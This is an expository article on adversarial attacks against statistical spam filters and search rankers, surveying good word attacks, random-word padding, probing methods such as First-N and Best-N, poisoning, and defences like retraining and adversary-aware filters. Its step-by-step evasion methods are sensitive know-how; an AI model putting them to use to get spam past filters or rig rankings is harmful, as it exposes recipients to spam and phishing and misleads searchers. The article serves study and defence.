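# Spam-filter evasion and search-ranking manipulation: adversarial text attacks on learned classifiers

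## How filters and search engines score text, and what it means to attack them

A spam filter labels email messages as spam or legitimate, and a search engine finds documents for a query and ranks them. Both assign text a numerical score, and since the 1990s people have changed their text to get scores that benefit them. Spammers reword messages to get them past filters. Web authors rewrite pages to rank higher in search results. This overlaps with search engine optimisation (SEO), the broader practice of changing a site to improve its ranking, by permitted or forbidden means.

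Spam-filter evasion and search-ranking manipulation overlap. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) defines spam as unwanted communication that a sender tries to deliver to an indiscriminate target despite measures to stop it. This definition also covers deceptive web pages, which search engines deliver. Some spammers use both channels by sending an email that contains only an odd phrase, such as "platypus race", in the hope that a curious recipient will search for it and land on the spammer's page.

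Much of the theory also started with email. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli date the study of adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get spam past a simple filter while leaving the message readable. Many researchers instead date the field to work on image recognition in 2014.

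### From words to a score

The usual first step is to discard word order and represent a message as a bag of words, a list with one entry, or feature, for every word in a vocabulary. In the simplest version, an entry is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, so the message becomes a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) that is mostly zeros. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, used half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. After dropping every feature that occurred fewer than ten times, they still had almost 290,000, some of them taken from message headers.

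This representation partly determines what an attacker can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) points out that a sender can only include or omit each word, so the effect of any single word on the result is limited. But a sender can add hundreds of words to one message.

A linear filter attaches a weight to each word, adds up the weights of the words present, and compares the sum with a threshold T:

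score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and the label is "spam" if score(x) > T.

Words that are more common in spam get positive weights, and words that are more common in legitimate mail get negative ones. The filter learns these weights from labelled mail, for instance with the naive Bayes method, which compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail.

Suppose a message offers a cheap mortgage, and the filter gives "cheap" a weight of 1.0, "mortgage" a weight of 1.5, and every other word in the message a weight of zero. The message scores 2.5, which exceeds the threshold of 1.0, so the filter labels it spam. To get it through, the spammer has to lower the score by at least 1.5. Deleting "cheap" lowers it only to 1.5, but deleting "mortgage" lowers it to exactly 1.0, which does not exceed the threshold. The spammer could also keep both words and add others whose negative weights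 total −1.5, which is the idea behind the good word attack.

### Where to put the threshold

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that ends up blocked; the false negative rate is the share of spam that gets through. Moving the threshold lowers one rate at the expense of the other, as four messages with the same weights show:

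| Message | Score | Label at T = 1.0 | Label at T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam with "cheap" and "mortgage" | 2.5 | spam | spam |
| Spam with "mortgage" only | 1.5 | spam | legitimate (false negative) |
| A bank's letter to a customer, with "mortgage" | 1.5 | spam (false positive) | legitimate |
| A friend's note about a "cheap" flight | 1.0 | legitimate | legitimate |

No threshold can classify both the second and third messages correctly, because the filter gives them the same score. Only more features or different weights could separate them.

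Which error is worse depends on the message. Cormack's example of a harmful false positive is a note from one's spouse to come home right away. Blocking an airline advertisement hardly matters. Blocking a ticket receipt does matter, but the traveller will notice it is missing and look for it. Losing a legitimate message usually does more harm than letting one more piece of spam into the inbox, although viruses and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) can reverse that. Some filters have a middle category. SpamBayes, an open-source filter, labels a message "unsure" if its score falls between two thresholds.

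To compare filters without fixing a threshold, researchers plot each filter's two error rates at every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Cormack put typical values for spam filters at 0.999 or more, which is impressive given that Hotmail users in one study he cites mislabelled about 3% of their own mail. But this figure describes mail as it happened to arrive and doesn't measure how well a filter handles a message rewritten to evade it. Lowd and Meek complained that most evaluations of the time ignored this problem.

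The threshold also affects how easy a filter is to evade. Lowd and Meek set theirs so that the filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to labelling errors. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to evade. The table suggests this is because reducing false positives requires a higher threshold, which leaves spam less far above it. At T = 2.0, the cheap-mortgage message is only 0.5 above the threshold, so deleting either word gets it past the filter.

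### From a score to a rank

A search engine also computes a score, the relevance score f(q, d), which estimates how well a document d answers a query q. Older formulas such as BM25 calculate it from word counts, while a neural ranker uses a neural network trained on examples. The engine scores each candidate document against the query and sorts them from highest to lowest, so it needs no threshold.

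Higher-ranked search results get far more clicks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, cite click rates of 36.4% for the first result, 12.5% for the second and 2.2% for the tenth. So it makes sense to define the attacker's aim as reaching the top k results, for some small k.

### The two attacks, stated formally

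An evasion attack changes an input after training so that the model misclassifies it. For a spam filter, the attacker starts from a message x and looks for a changed message x′ such that

score(x′) ≤ T and cost(x, x′) ≤ B,

where B is the most damage to the message that the attacker will accept. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, state the same problem without a budget, as a search for the cheapest message that the filter labels legitimate. In their account x is the message that makes the best sales pitch, and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to it:

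cost(x, x′) = a₁|x′₁ − x₁| + … + aₙ|x′ₙ − xₙ|,

with a price aᵢ for changing each word. If every price is 1, the cost is simply the number of changed words, and the best move in the mortgage example is to delete "mortgage". But a mortgage seller would rather not. Suppose that deleting either sales word costs 5, that adding a harmless word costs 1, and that several harmless words with a weight of −0.5 are available. Now the cheapest solution is to add three of them, at a cost of 3. Prices like these are why spam so often carries irrelevant text.

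The attacker may not want the message that gets through with the fewest changes. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should involve as little change as possible. In their formulation, the attacker fixes a maximum distance from the original and pushes the score as far to the wrong side as possible within it, which is sensible for someone who does not know exactly where the decision boundary is. Huang and colleagues add that a real spammer can stop searching at any message that gets through and is close enough to the original. Both arguments favour modelling the attacker as limiting the amount of change rather than minimising it.

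A ranking attack changes a document so that a search engine ranks it higher for a query than it deserves. The attacker starts from a document d outside the top k and looks for a changed document d′ such that

rank(q, d′) ≤ k and similarity(d, d′) ≥ ε,

where rank 1 is the top of the list and ε is the least similarity to the original that the attacker will accept. The similarity condition comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, a study of attacks that replace words with synonyms. Another way to limit the change is to cap the share of words that the attacker may replace. Even then the number of possible documents explodes: a text of 100 words with five options for each word has 5¹⁰⁰ versions, about 8 followed by 69 zeros, so nobody can check them all.

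Published success rates often use a weaker condition than the one above. In *PRADA*, an attack succeeds if it raises the document's rank at all. A move from 90th place to 89th counts as much as a move to first, though hardly any searcher would notice the smaller change.

### What changes when the target is a rank

A spam filter's threshold stays fixed until its operator resets it or retrains the filter. To enter a search engine's top k results, a page must outscore the document currently in place k, which its own author can also revise. Suppose four pages score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 for a query, and k is 2. The author of the third page rewrites it, raising its score to 0.82, and it takes second place. If the author of the displaced page then raises its score from 0.80 to 0.85, the rewritten page drops back to third, even though its text and score haven't changed. Spammers don't displace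 one another this way in email, so a thousand of them can get past the same filter on the same day.

Search engines also give attackers more feedback than spam filters do. Anyone can type a query and see which pages rank highest, though not their scores and usually not the whole list. A spammer often can't tell what happened to a message, because filters typically move spam to a quarantine folder that the recipient rarely opens. Lowd and Meek therefore distinguish passive attacks, in which the spammer guesses, from active attacks, in which the spammer has access to the filter as a user, sends test messages and sees how they are labeled. Even without this access, Cormack notes, a sender can learn something about the filter from the fact that the mail server did not reject a message.

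Text altered to fool a spam filter or a search engine must still serve its purpose. Spam must keep its payload, such as a product name or a link, but the prose around it can be poor, since Cormack estimates that a campaign can be profitable if one recipient in ten thousand, or fewer, responds. A web page must inform or persuade the visitors that its new rank brings in, so researchers who study ranking attacks usually require that the meaning stay the same. They mostly check this by machine. *PRADA*, by Wu and colleagues, uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector and measures how similar the two vectors are. High similarity is some evidence that the meaning survived, but a human reader could still find the new text odd.

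### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. For a linear filter, these are the weights and the threshold, and planning the attack takes little more than arithmetic. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. These may include scores, or only the final decision, which is "spam" or "legitimate" for a filter and a list of results for a search engine. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as an attack by someone who knows the type of model but not its weights.

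Biggio and Roli observe that anyone who attacks a classifier at least knows what it is for, and so has a fair idea of what data it was trained on and which changes to an input might affect its output. The attacker can then train a surrogate model to imitate the target and use its weights, which are all visible, to work out the changes. These changes often work on the target too, because models that learn the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Search engines are convenient to imitate because every results page can serve as a training example. In *PRADA*, Wu and colleagues sent a collection of queries to the target ranker, treated the top results as relevant documents, trained a surrogate on them, and used it to find which words to replace.

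How much an attacker can learn from a filter's decisions alone depends partly on how many test messages they can send. Lowd and Meek studied linear filters whose features record which words are present. They proved that, if all changes count equally, an attacker can use yes-or-no answers to find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. Huang and colleagues argue that this can still be far too many when there are hundreds of thousands of words. They also note that each test has to be a real email, because an attacker can't send feature values directly to the filter.

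White-box studies are still worth doing because they show the worst case. Huang and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, following the principle from cryptography that a system should not depend on secrecy it may lose. But the worst case is a poor guide to what attackers usually do. NIST describes a study in which researchers looked through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

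### Before training or after it

Evasion does not change the model. Poisoning means planting data that a system will later learn from, in order to corrupt the model. The term also covers planting documents for a system to retrieve, even if it never trains on them.

Poisoning a spam filter to make it block legitimate mail is easier than poisoning it to let spam through. Huang and colleagues reasoned that users seldom mark real spam as legitimate but readily mark a strange message full of ordinary words as spam. A filter that trains on enough such messages gives those ordinary words higher spam scores and starts to block normal correspondence. The owner may then switch the filter off, which lets all the spam in.

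In practice, the same message can evade a filter and later help train it, because a filter that retrains on its users' reports will eventually train on messages that got past it. This gives the defender fresh examples of the latest tricks, but it also gives the spammer some influence over the next version of the filter.

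## Statistical spam filters and the good word attack (1998–2008)

Early spam filters relied on handwritten rules instead of learned weights. As late as 2000, *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, by Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, described hand-made keyword patterns as the basis of most filters. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham found that the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam but also flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. After about six months of writing such rules, he was still struggling to catch the last few percent of spam, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

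In 1998 Sahami, Dumais and colleagues proposed, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, that filters learn from labelled mail instead of relying on hand-written rules. They argued that users have to keep revising such rules as spam changes, and that a rule answers only yes or no, with no degree of confidence. They trained a naive Bayes filter on 1,538 messages and, to protect legitimate mail, blocked a message only if its estimated probability of being spam exceeded 99.9%. On 251 later messages, the filter caught 94.3% of the spam using words alone, and 97.1% of what it blocked was spam. Adding about 35 typical phrases and 20 other clues, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu, raised those figures to 98.3% and 100%.

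They also tried the filter on a week of one user's mail. It caught 36 of the 45 spam messages and blocked three of the 177 legitimate ones. One was spam that somebody had forwarded to the user with the comment "Check out this spam", and the other two were news stories about hype in the search engine industry.

Graham's essay made the idea popular four years later, though he told the computing association USENIX that he had only invented a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. His filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, but he had both trained and tested it on his own mail.

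### From word counts to weights

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a message x is spam:

P(spam | x) / P(legit | x) = [P(spam) / P(legit)] × [P(x | spam) / P(x | legit)].

The last factor is the difficult one, since nobody has enough mail to estimate how often an exact combination of words occurs. Naive Bayes gets round this by assuming that, within each class, every word occurs independently of the others. The factor then splits into one ratio per word, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

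log odds = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)].

Suppose word i occurs in a share pᵢ of spam and a share qᵢ of legitimate mail. If the word is present, it contributes log(pᵢ / qᵢ). If it is absent, it contributes log((1 − pᵢ) / (1 − qᵢ)), which is close to zero for a rare word. The word's weight is the difference between the two:

wᵢ = log(pᵢ / qᵢ) − log((1 − pᵢ) / (1 − qᵢ)).

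The terms that do not depend on the message can move into the threshold, which leaves the linear filter described earlier. If "mortgage" occurs in 9 of every 1,000 spam messages and 2 of every 1,000 legitimate ones, its weight is about 1.5 (using natural logarithms). If "meeting" occurs in 10 of every 1,000 spam messages and 27 of every 1,000 legitimate ones, its weight is about −1.0.

The independence assumption is false, because words like "mortgage" and "refinance" tend to appear together. Sahami and colleagues did not trust the resulting probabilities much, although they found the 99.9% cut-off reasonable in practice. An attacker can exploit the assumption because the sum contains no term for whether the words belong in the same message. The cheap-mortgage message scored 2.5 against a threshold of 1.0. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 1.5, which is still spam. Adding a second word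 of weight −1.0 lowers it to 0.5, and the message passes the filter with its sales pitch unchanged.

Graham thought spammers would have trouble finding such words. The best ones differ from person to person. He received a lot of mail containing "Lisp", a programming language, and no spam that did, so the word worked almost like a password. He therefore wanted every user to have a personal filter. In one of his own examples, though, an advertisement for web hosting got through because it happened to mention three other programming languages (Perl, Python and Tcl) and the surname of a friend.

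### Misspellings, spaces and random words

Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that a spammer can get past a Bayesian filter only by using fewer bad words or adding more good ones. Spammers first tried to disguise the bad words by writing "V1agra", putting spaces between letters, or breaking words up with invisible formatting code. Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, a report from a conference at MIT, noted that basic word-blocking software might miss such spellings.

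These tricks backfired against filters that learn. Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, or odds of about 65 to 1 and 5,000 to 1. Legitimate correspondents sometimes write "Viagra" but almost never "V1agra", so once the disguised spelling has appeared in a few spam messages, it is stronger evidence of spam than the correct one. The gap was unusually wide because much of Graham's legitimate mail was about spam. Still, a misspelling helps only until the filter learns it, so a spammer would have to be the first to use nearly every misspelling in the message.

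Spammers kept disguising their messages anyway. In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, John Graham-Cumming analysed 28 million spam messages collected by the security company Sophos between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% used some trick to hide or distort content, and about 20% used simple misspelling or spacing. According to conference notes on the Apache Software Foundation's wiki, Geoff Hulten of Microsoft found that the average number of tricks per message in Hotmail's spam had risen from 1.33 to 1.73 in about a year. But messages with no tricks were also becoming more common in the Sophos collection, and Graham-Cumming thought some spammers had realised that the tricks gave them away.

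Adding good words seems more promising, but spammers began by adding random words from a dictionary. In 2003 Graham considered this roughly neutral, since most random words had never occurred in his mail. Others found it nearly useless or counterproductive. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reported adding random words to a short spam message and sending the variants through POPFile, a filter he wrote. Only 0.04% got through.

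Lowd and Meek measured the effect of random words on their Hotmail filters by averaging the weights of about 23,000 dictionary words. The average was positive, so a random word made a message look more like spam. For their naive Bayes filter, adding 132 random words would roughly double the distance between a typical blocked message and the threshold. They explained that most email was spam by then, and much of it contained random words, so a rare dictionary word was more likely to have come from a spammer than from a friend. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, add that people use a fairly small vocabulary in ordinary mail, and randomly chosen words mostly fall outside it.

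Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, got a different answer in 2004. They took one very short advertisement for anti-spyware software and made 1,000 variants for each number of added words, first with words from a dictionary and then from a list of common English words, minus a few typical of spam. A filter called CRM114, which looks at sequences of words, caught every variant. SpamBayes, the filter with an "unsure" category, did much worse:

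| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little. With 100 common words added, 735 of the 1,000 variants still passed as legitimate. Wittel and Wu suggested that their training mail, or the way the filters combined scores, might explain why random words worked better for them than for Graham-Cumming. The test used a single advertisement, and critics objected that the messages had almost no header information, which Bayesian filters normally use. According to the Apache notes, one of the two researchers explained that they had removed the headers because the spam and the legitimate mail came from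 different collections, so the headers alone would have identified the spam. That is a fair reason, but SpamBayes still had less information than it would have had in use.

Common words can be even more effective against a filter that counts repetitions. Most Bayesian filters of the time recorded only whether a word was present, but POPFile counted every occurrence. Guillion and Graham-Cumming took a drug advertisement that POPFile had correctly blocked and added the word "one" 1,000 times. "One" was only slightly more typical of legitimate mail, with a probability of 0.54 against 0.46 for spam. Each occurrence therefore lowered the log odds of spam by only about 0.14, but a thousand lowered them by about 143, and the advertisement had started at about +8.7. They also found that 50% to 80% of the most common English words were more typical of legitimate mail than of spam in the word databases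 of several long-time users. So personal filters protect against this attack less well than Graham had hoped, at least when they let a weak clue count without limit. Capping the number of times a word counts in one message would stop the attack.

### Finding the good words

In the good word attack, a spammer adds words chosen for their negative weights in the filter. This attack became the standard example in the field. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* that earlier research on evading spam filters had mostly concentrated on it. Lowd and Meek (2005) were the first to carefully measure how many words the attack needs and examine how a spammer could find them.

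They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of that month. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which for this task is the same thing as logistic regression. It is also a linear filter:

P(spam | x) / P(legit | x) = exp(λ₀ + λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ).

Naive Bayes computes each word's weight from that word's own counts, while the maximum entropy filter adjusts all its weights together to label the training messages correctly. This made it more accurate. When both filters were set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

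To compare the filters' resistance, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. An attack can therefore be measured by the number of words it needs to reach −1, although this number is calculated from average weights rather than by counting the messages that got past.

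A spammer without access to the filter has to guess which words are good. Lowd and Meek tried the most frequent words in news articles, written English, spoken English and Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. This worked, but it took between 845 and 2,110 words because most of these words are frequent in spam too. A better list ranks words by how much more often they occur in ordinary English than in spam, which is easy to collect. With the best source of ordinary English for each filter, the attack took 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. The spammer would also have to choose a source that suits the filter, since news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, at 735 words.

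A spammer who can test messages against the filter can choose words more effectively. Graham-Cumming had tried this by sending one user 10,000 messages containing random words, each with a hidden image that showed whether the user had opened it. He found a small set of words that got messages past the filter. But nearly every test message is wasted if the filter blocks almost all of them. Lowd and Meek improved on this method by starting from a message right at the threshold, where a single word can change the label.

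The First-N method begins with one message that the filter labels legitimate and one that it labels spam. It removes words from the legitimate message that do not occur in the spam, then adds words from the spam, one at a time, until the label changes. The last two versions differ by only one word, so one is barely legitimate and the other barely spam. The method then tests words from a dictionary by adding each one separately to the barely spam version. If the label changes to legitimate, the word is good. The search stops when it has found N good words.

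First-N finds good words but cannot measure their strength, because the filter returns only a yes-or-no answer and not how far the score moved. Best-N estimates their strength by comparing them with spam words. It first tests words on the barely-legitimate version to find those that turn it into spam. It then adds one of these spam words and a good word to the barely-spam version. If the filter labels the result legitimate, the good word must outweigh the spam word. Repeating this with different spam words narrows the list to the strongest good words.

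Lowd and Meek ran each method 100 times against each filter. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets:

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, while even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Graham-Cumming pointed out that a defender can defeat active attacks by cutting off feedback, for example by disabling remote images and delivery errors. But Wittel and Wu had noted that a spammer can use an account behind the target filter to see which messages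 arrive, and blocking images doesn't prevent that.

### Why the more accurate filter was easier to beat

When the attacker used a guessed word list, the maximum entropy filter was slightly harder to beat than naive Bayes. Once the attacker could send test messages, it became much easier to beat, and even First-N did better against it than Best-N did against naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek traced this to the filters' weights. The average negative weights were almost the same, at −0.023 for maximum entropy and −0.024 for naive Bayes, but the most negative weight was −0.63 for maximum entropy and only −0.13 for naive Bayes. Even an attacker who knew every weight would need at least eight words to reach a total weight of −1 against naive Bayes, while two might be enough against maximum entropy.

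Large weights help on ordinary mail, where a few strongly indicative words can decide a difficult case, but they also help an attacker who can find those words. An attacker who guesses will miss most of them, which is why the difference appeared only in the active attacks.

Lowd and Meek tried to make the maximum entropy filter harder to beat by retraining it with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have closed the gap while making the filter somewhat less accurate on normal mail.

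These numbers come from one filter that all users shared, so they don't settle Graham's argument for personal filters. A list found by testing one account might work poorly on another. But the weakness does not seem to be limited to Hotmail's data. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) cites an experiment by Webb and colleagues that tested four kinds of filter on about a million messages from several collections. The filters' accuracy was as high as 98% on normal mail, but fell to between 50% and 75% when the spam included portions of legitimate messages.

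### Retraining

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and rejected most of them. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could find real paragraphs that contain the same words. The filter could give random wrong answers to confuse anyone testing it, but the spammer could repeat each test, and the errors would also hurt ordinary users. They also doubted a proposal by Dalvi and colleagues to anticipate the attacker's best move, because it assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the filter.

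The remaining defense was frequent retraining. If spammers overuse a good word, retraining raises its pᵢ until the word is no longer good. To test this, Lowd and Meek split their 10,000 test messages in half. They attacked each spam message in the first half by adding words from a list of 1,000, one at a time, until the message passed the filter or they had added 100 words. They then retrained the filters with these messages included and attacked the second half in the same way.

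Without retraining, the First-N attack reduced the amount of spam blocked by 62.5% for naive Bayes and 99.8% for maximum entropy. Best-N reduced it by 87.2% and 99.9%. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much attacked spam as they had blocked normal spam before, usually slightly more and at worst 0.15% less.

The test favored the defender in two ways. The attacker kept using the same word lists after the filter had learned them, whereas a real spammer could search for new ones. Lowd and Meek also duplicated the attacked messages in the training data to give them extra weight, and chose the number of copies that worked best on the test data. They called the experiments preliminary and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that an operator can retrain faster than spammers find new words.

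### Judging a message in parts

Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a filter that would resist added good words without having seen the attack before. Good words work because the filter adds up the scores for the whole message, so they offset the sales pitch. The researchers therefore divided each message into parts and had the filter classify the message as spam if any part looked like spam. Other researchers had devised this method, called multiple-instance learning, to predict the effects of drugs. A drug molecule can take several shapes, and it works if any one of them binds to its target.

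The filter estimates a spam probability pⱼ for each part j and combines them as

P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ).

If a sales pitch gets a spam probability of 0.90 and a block of innocent text gets 0.05, the whole message gets 1 − 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.905. The innocent text cannot lower the probability below 0.90.

The defense then depends on separating the pitch from the added words. The simplest of the four methods cuts the message in half, since spammers usually put the good words at the beginning or the end. The most successful sorts the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking parts. In the mortgage example, "cheap" and "mortgage" would go into the spam-like part and "meeting" into the legitimate-looking part, where it could no longer lower the score of the other two words. The other two methods compare a message with the average spam and the average legitimate message.

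The researchers used 36,674 messages from a public collection, sorted by date into eleven batches, and trained on each batch before testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to a randomly chosen half of the spam in each test batch. For every filter they set the threshold so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam, then measured the share of all spam that it caught:

| Filter | Spam caught, no added words | Spam caught, 500 added words |
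|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Multiple-instance, message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Multiple-instance, words sorted by type | 96.3% | 92.7% |

The support vector machine is another kind of linear filter. Only half the spam contained added words, so a result of 50% suggests that nearly all the altered messages got past naive Bayes. They did so even though the filters, which used only 500 features, ignored about nine in ten of the added words.

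Sorting by type performs about two percentage points worse on normal mail but much better under attack. Jorgensen and colleagues tried ignoring legitimate-looking words altogether. The resulting filters were immune to the attack but never caught more than about 76% of the spam. A filter needs those words to recognise legitimate mail, so it cannot simply ignore them.

Jorgensen and colleagues also repeated the retraining test. Putting ten good words into half of the training spam made almost every filter more resistant. After training with thirty, adding good words to a message began to make it easier to catch. The exception was the filter that sorts words by type, which did 5.5% worse after training with ten words, though it was still the best. They warned that retraining helped this much only because the training and test messages drew on the same list of good words, a list that their own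 method did not require.

Cutting a message in half works only if the good words stay together. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered them through the sales pitch, the share of spam caught by that filter fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. Scattering made no difference to the filter that sorts words by type, because it doesn't depend on position. They also tested a better-informed attacker, who had the training mail and the list of 500 features and added every good word among those features to every spam message. The ordinary filters then caught less than 6% of the spam. The filter that sorts words by type caught 74.3%, but almost a quarter of what it blocked was legitimate mail, and they counted it as defeated along with the rest.

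## Spam filtering as a game between two adapting sides (2004–2018)

A filter that retrains on attacked spam always adapts after the spammer does. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spam filtering as a game in which each side has its own gains and costs. They tried to anticipate attacks by working out the spammer's best move and building a filter to counter it.

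In their experiments, the filter gained 1 point for every message it labelled correctly and lost 1 for every spam message it missed. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message. These values determine the filter's threshold. With a penalty of 10, it should block a message only if the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1. The spammer gained 20 points for every message that got through, minus the points deducted for changing it.

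### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues first let the spammer play against an ordinary naive Bayes filter. Let gap(x) be the distance between a message's score and the threshold. For each word i, let gᵢ be the amount by which changing that word lowers the score, and Wᵢ the price of the change. The variable δᵢ is 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 otherwise. The cheapest disguise then solves an integer program:

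minimise Σ Wᵢδᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢδᵢ ≥ gap(x) and every δᵢ being 0 or 1.

If the total price is less than the 20 points at stake, the spammer sends the disguised message. Otherwise the message goes out unchanged.

This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Rounding the scores to whole steps makes it manageable, because a program can then build up the answer word by word, storing the lowest-cost way to achieve each possible reduction in score. If every added word has the same cost, the spammer can just add the strongest good words first.

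### A filter that expects the disguise

The filter's reply rests on one change to Bayes' rule. An ordinary filter estimates how often spammers write the message x′ in front of it. The adversary-aware filter estimates how often they would write any message that they would then turn into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have left it unchanged. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same because legitimate senders are assumed not to disguise their messages.

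In the cheap-mortgage example, adding "meeting" and a second word of weight −1.0, say "agenda", lowered the message's score to 0.5, below the threshold of 1.0. Suppose each of these words occurs in 10 of every 1,000 spam messages. Under the independence assumption, spam with neither word is then 9,801 times as common as otherwise identical spam with both, and spam with only "meeting" and spam with only "agenda" are each 99 times as common. The spammer would turn all of these into the message with both words. Including spam that already had both, the estimated probability that a spam message reaches the filter in this form is 9,801 + 99 + 99 + 1 = 10,000 times the ordinary estimate. This raises the log odds of spam by about 9.2, and the filter blocks the message.

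A colleague's note that contains the words "meeting" and "agenda" but not "mortgage" is safe. Removing either word would still leave the note far below the threshold, so no spammer would have needed to add that word.

The filter cannot search through every possible original message. But the spammer's best disguise contains no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one of them must make the filter label the message as spam again. Dalvi and colleagues used this to narrow the search, and found that counting only the originals that differ by a single word worked well in practice. In the mortgage example, this shortcut still multiplies the estimate by 199.

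They tested the filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add 20 words, add 200 characters' worth of words, or replace 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. At a false-positive penalty of 10, the two filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

| Spammer's move | Missed by plain naive Bayes | Missed by adversary-aware filter |
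|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, paid by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter did as well against spam with added words as the old one had done against unaltered spam. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages. Plain naive Bayes blocked two, while the new filter blocked none when the spammer added words and one when the spammer used synonyms. Dalvi and colleagues explained that a spammer is unlikely to send unaltered spam, so the new filter is more likely to accept a legitimate message that resembles it.

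### What the filter takes for granted

That benefit of the doubt is also a weakness. Taken literally, the formula gives a probability of zero to any obvious spam that its sender had the means to disguise, so a spammer who changes nothing gets through. A careful spammer can too. If the mortgage message contains a third word of weight −1.0, it scores −0.5, and removing any one of the three good words no longer turns it back into spam, so the filter treats it as undisguised. The protection depends on the spammer adding exactly as many words as the old filter required.

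Dalvi and colleagues explicitly assumed that the spammer believes the filter is still plain naive Bayes. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, object that each side therefore adapts only once. Game theorists would usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. But ten words, each either present or absent, allow 1,024 different messages, and a filter can label each message spam or legitimate, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters. Dalvi and colleagues considered finding an equilibrium hopeless in general, and they doubted that real spammers would play an equilibrium strategy anyway.

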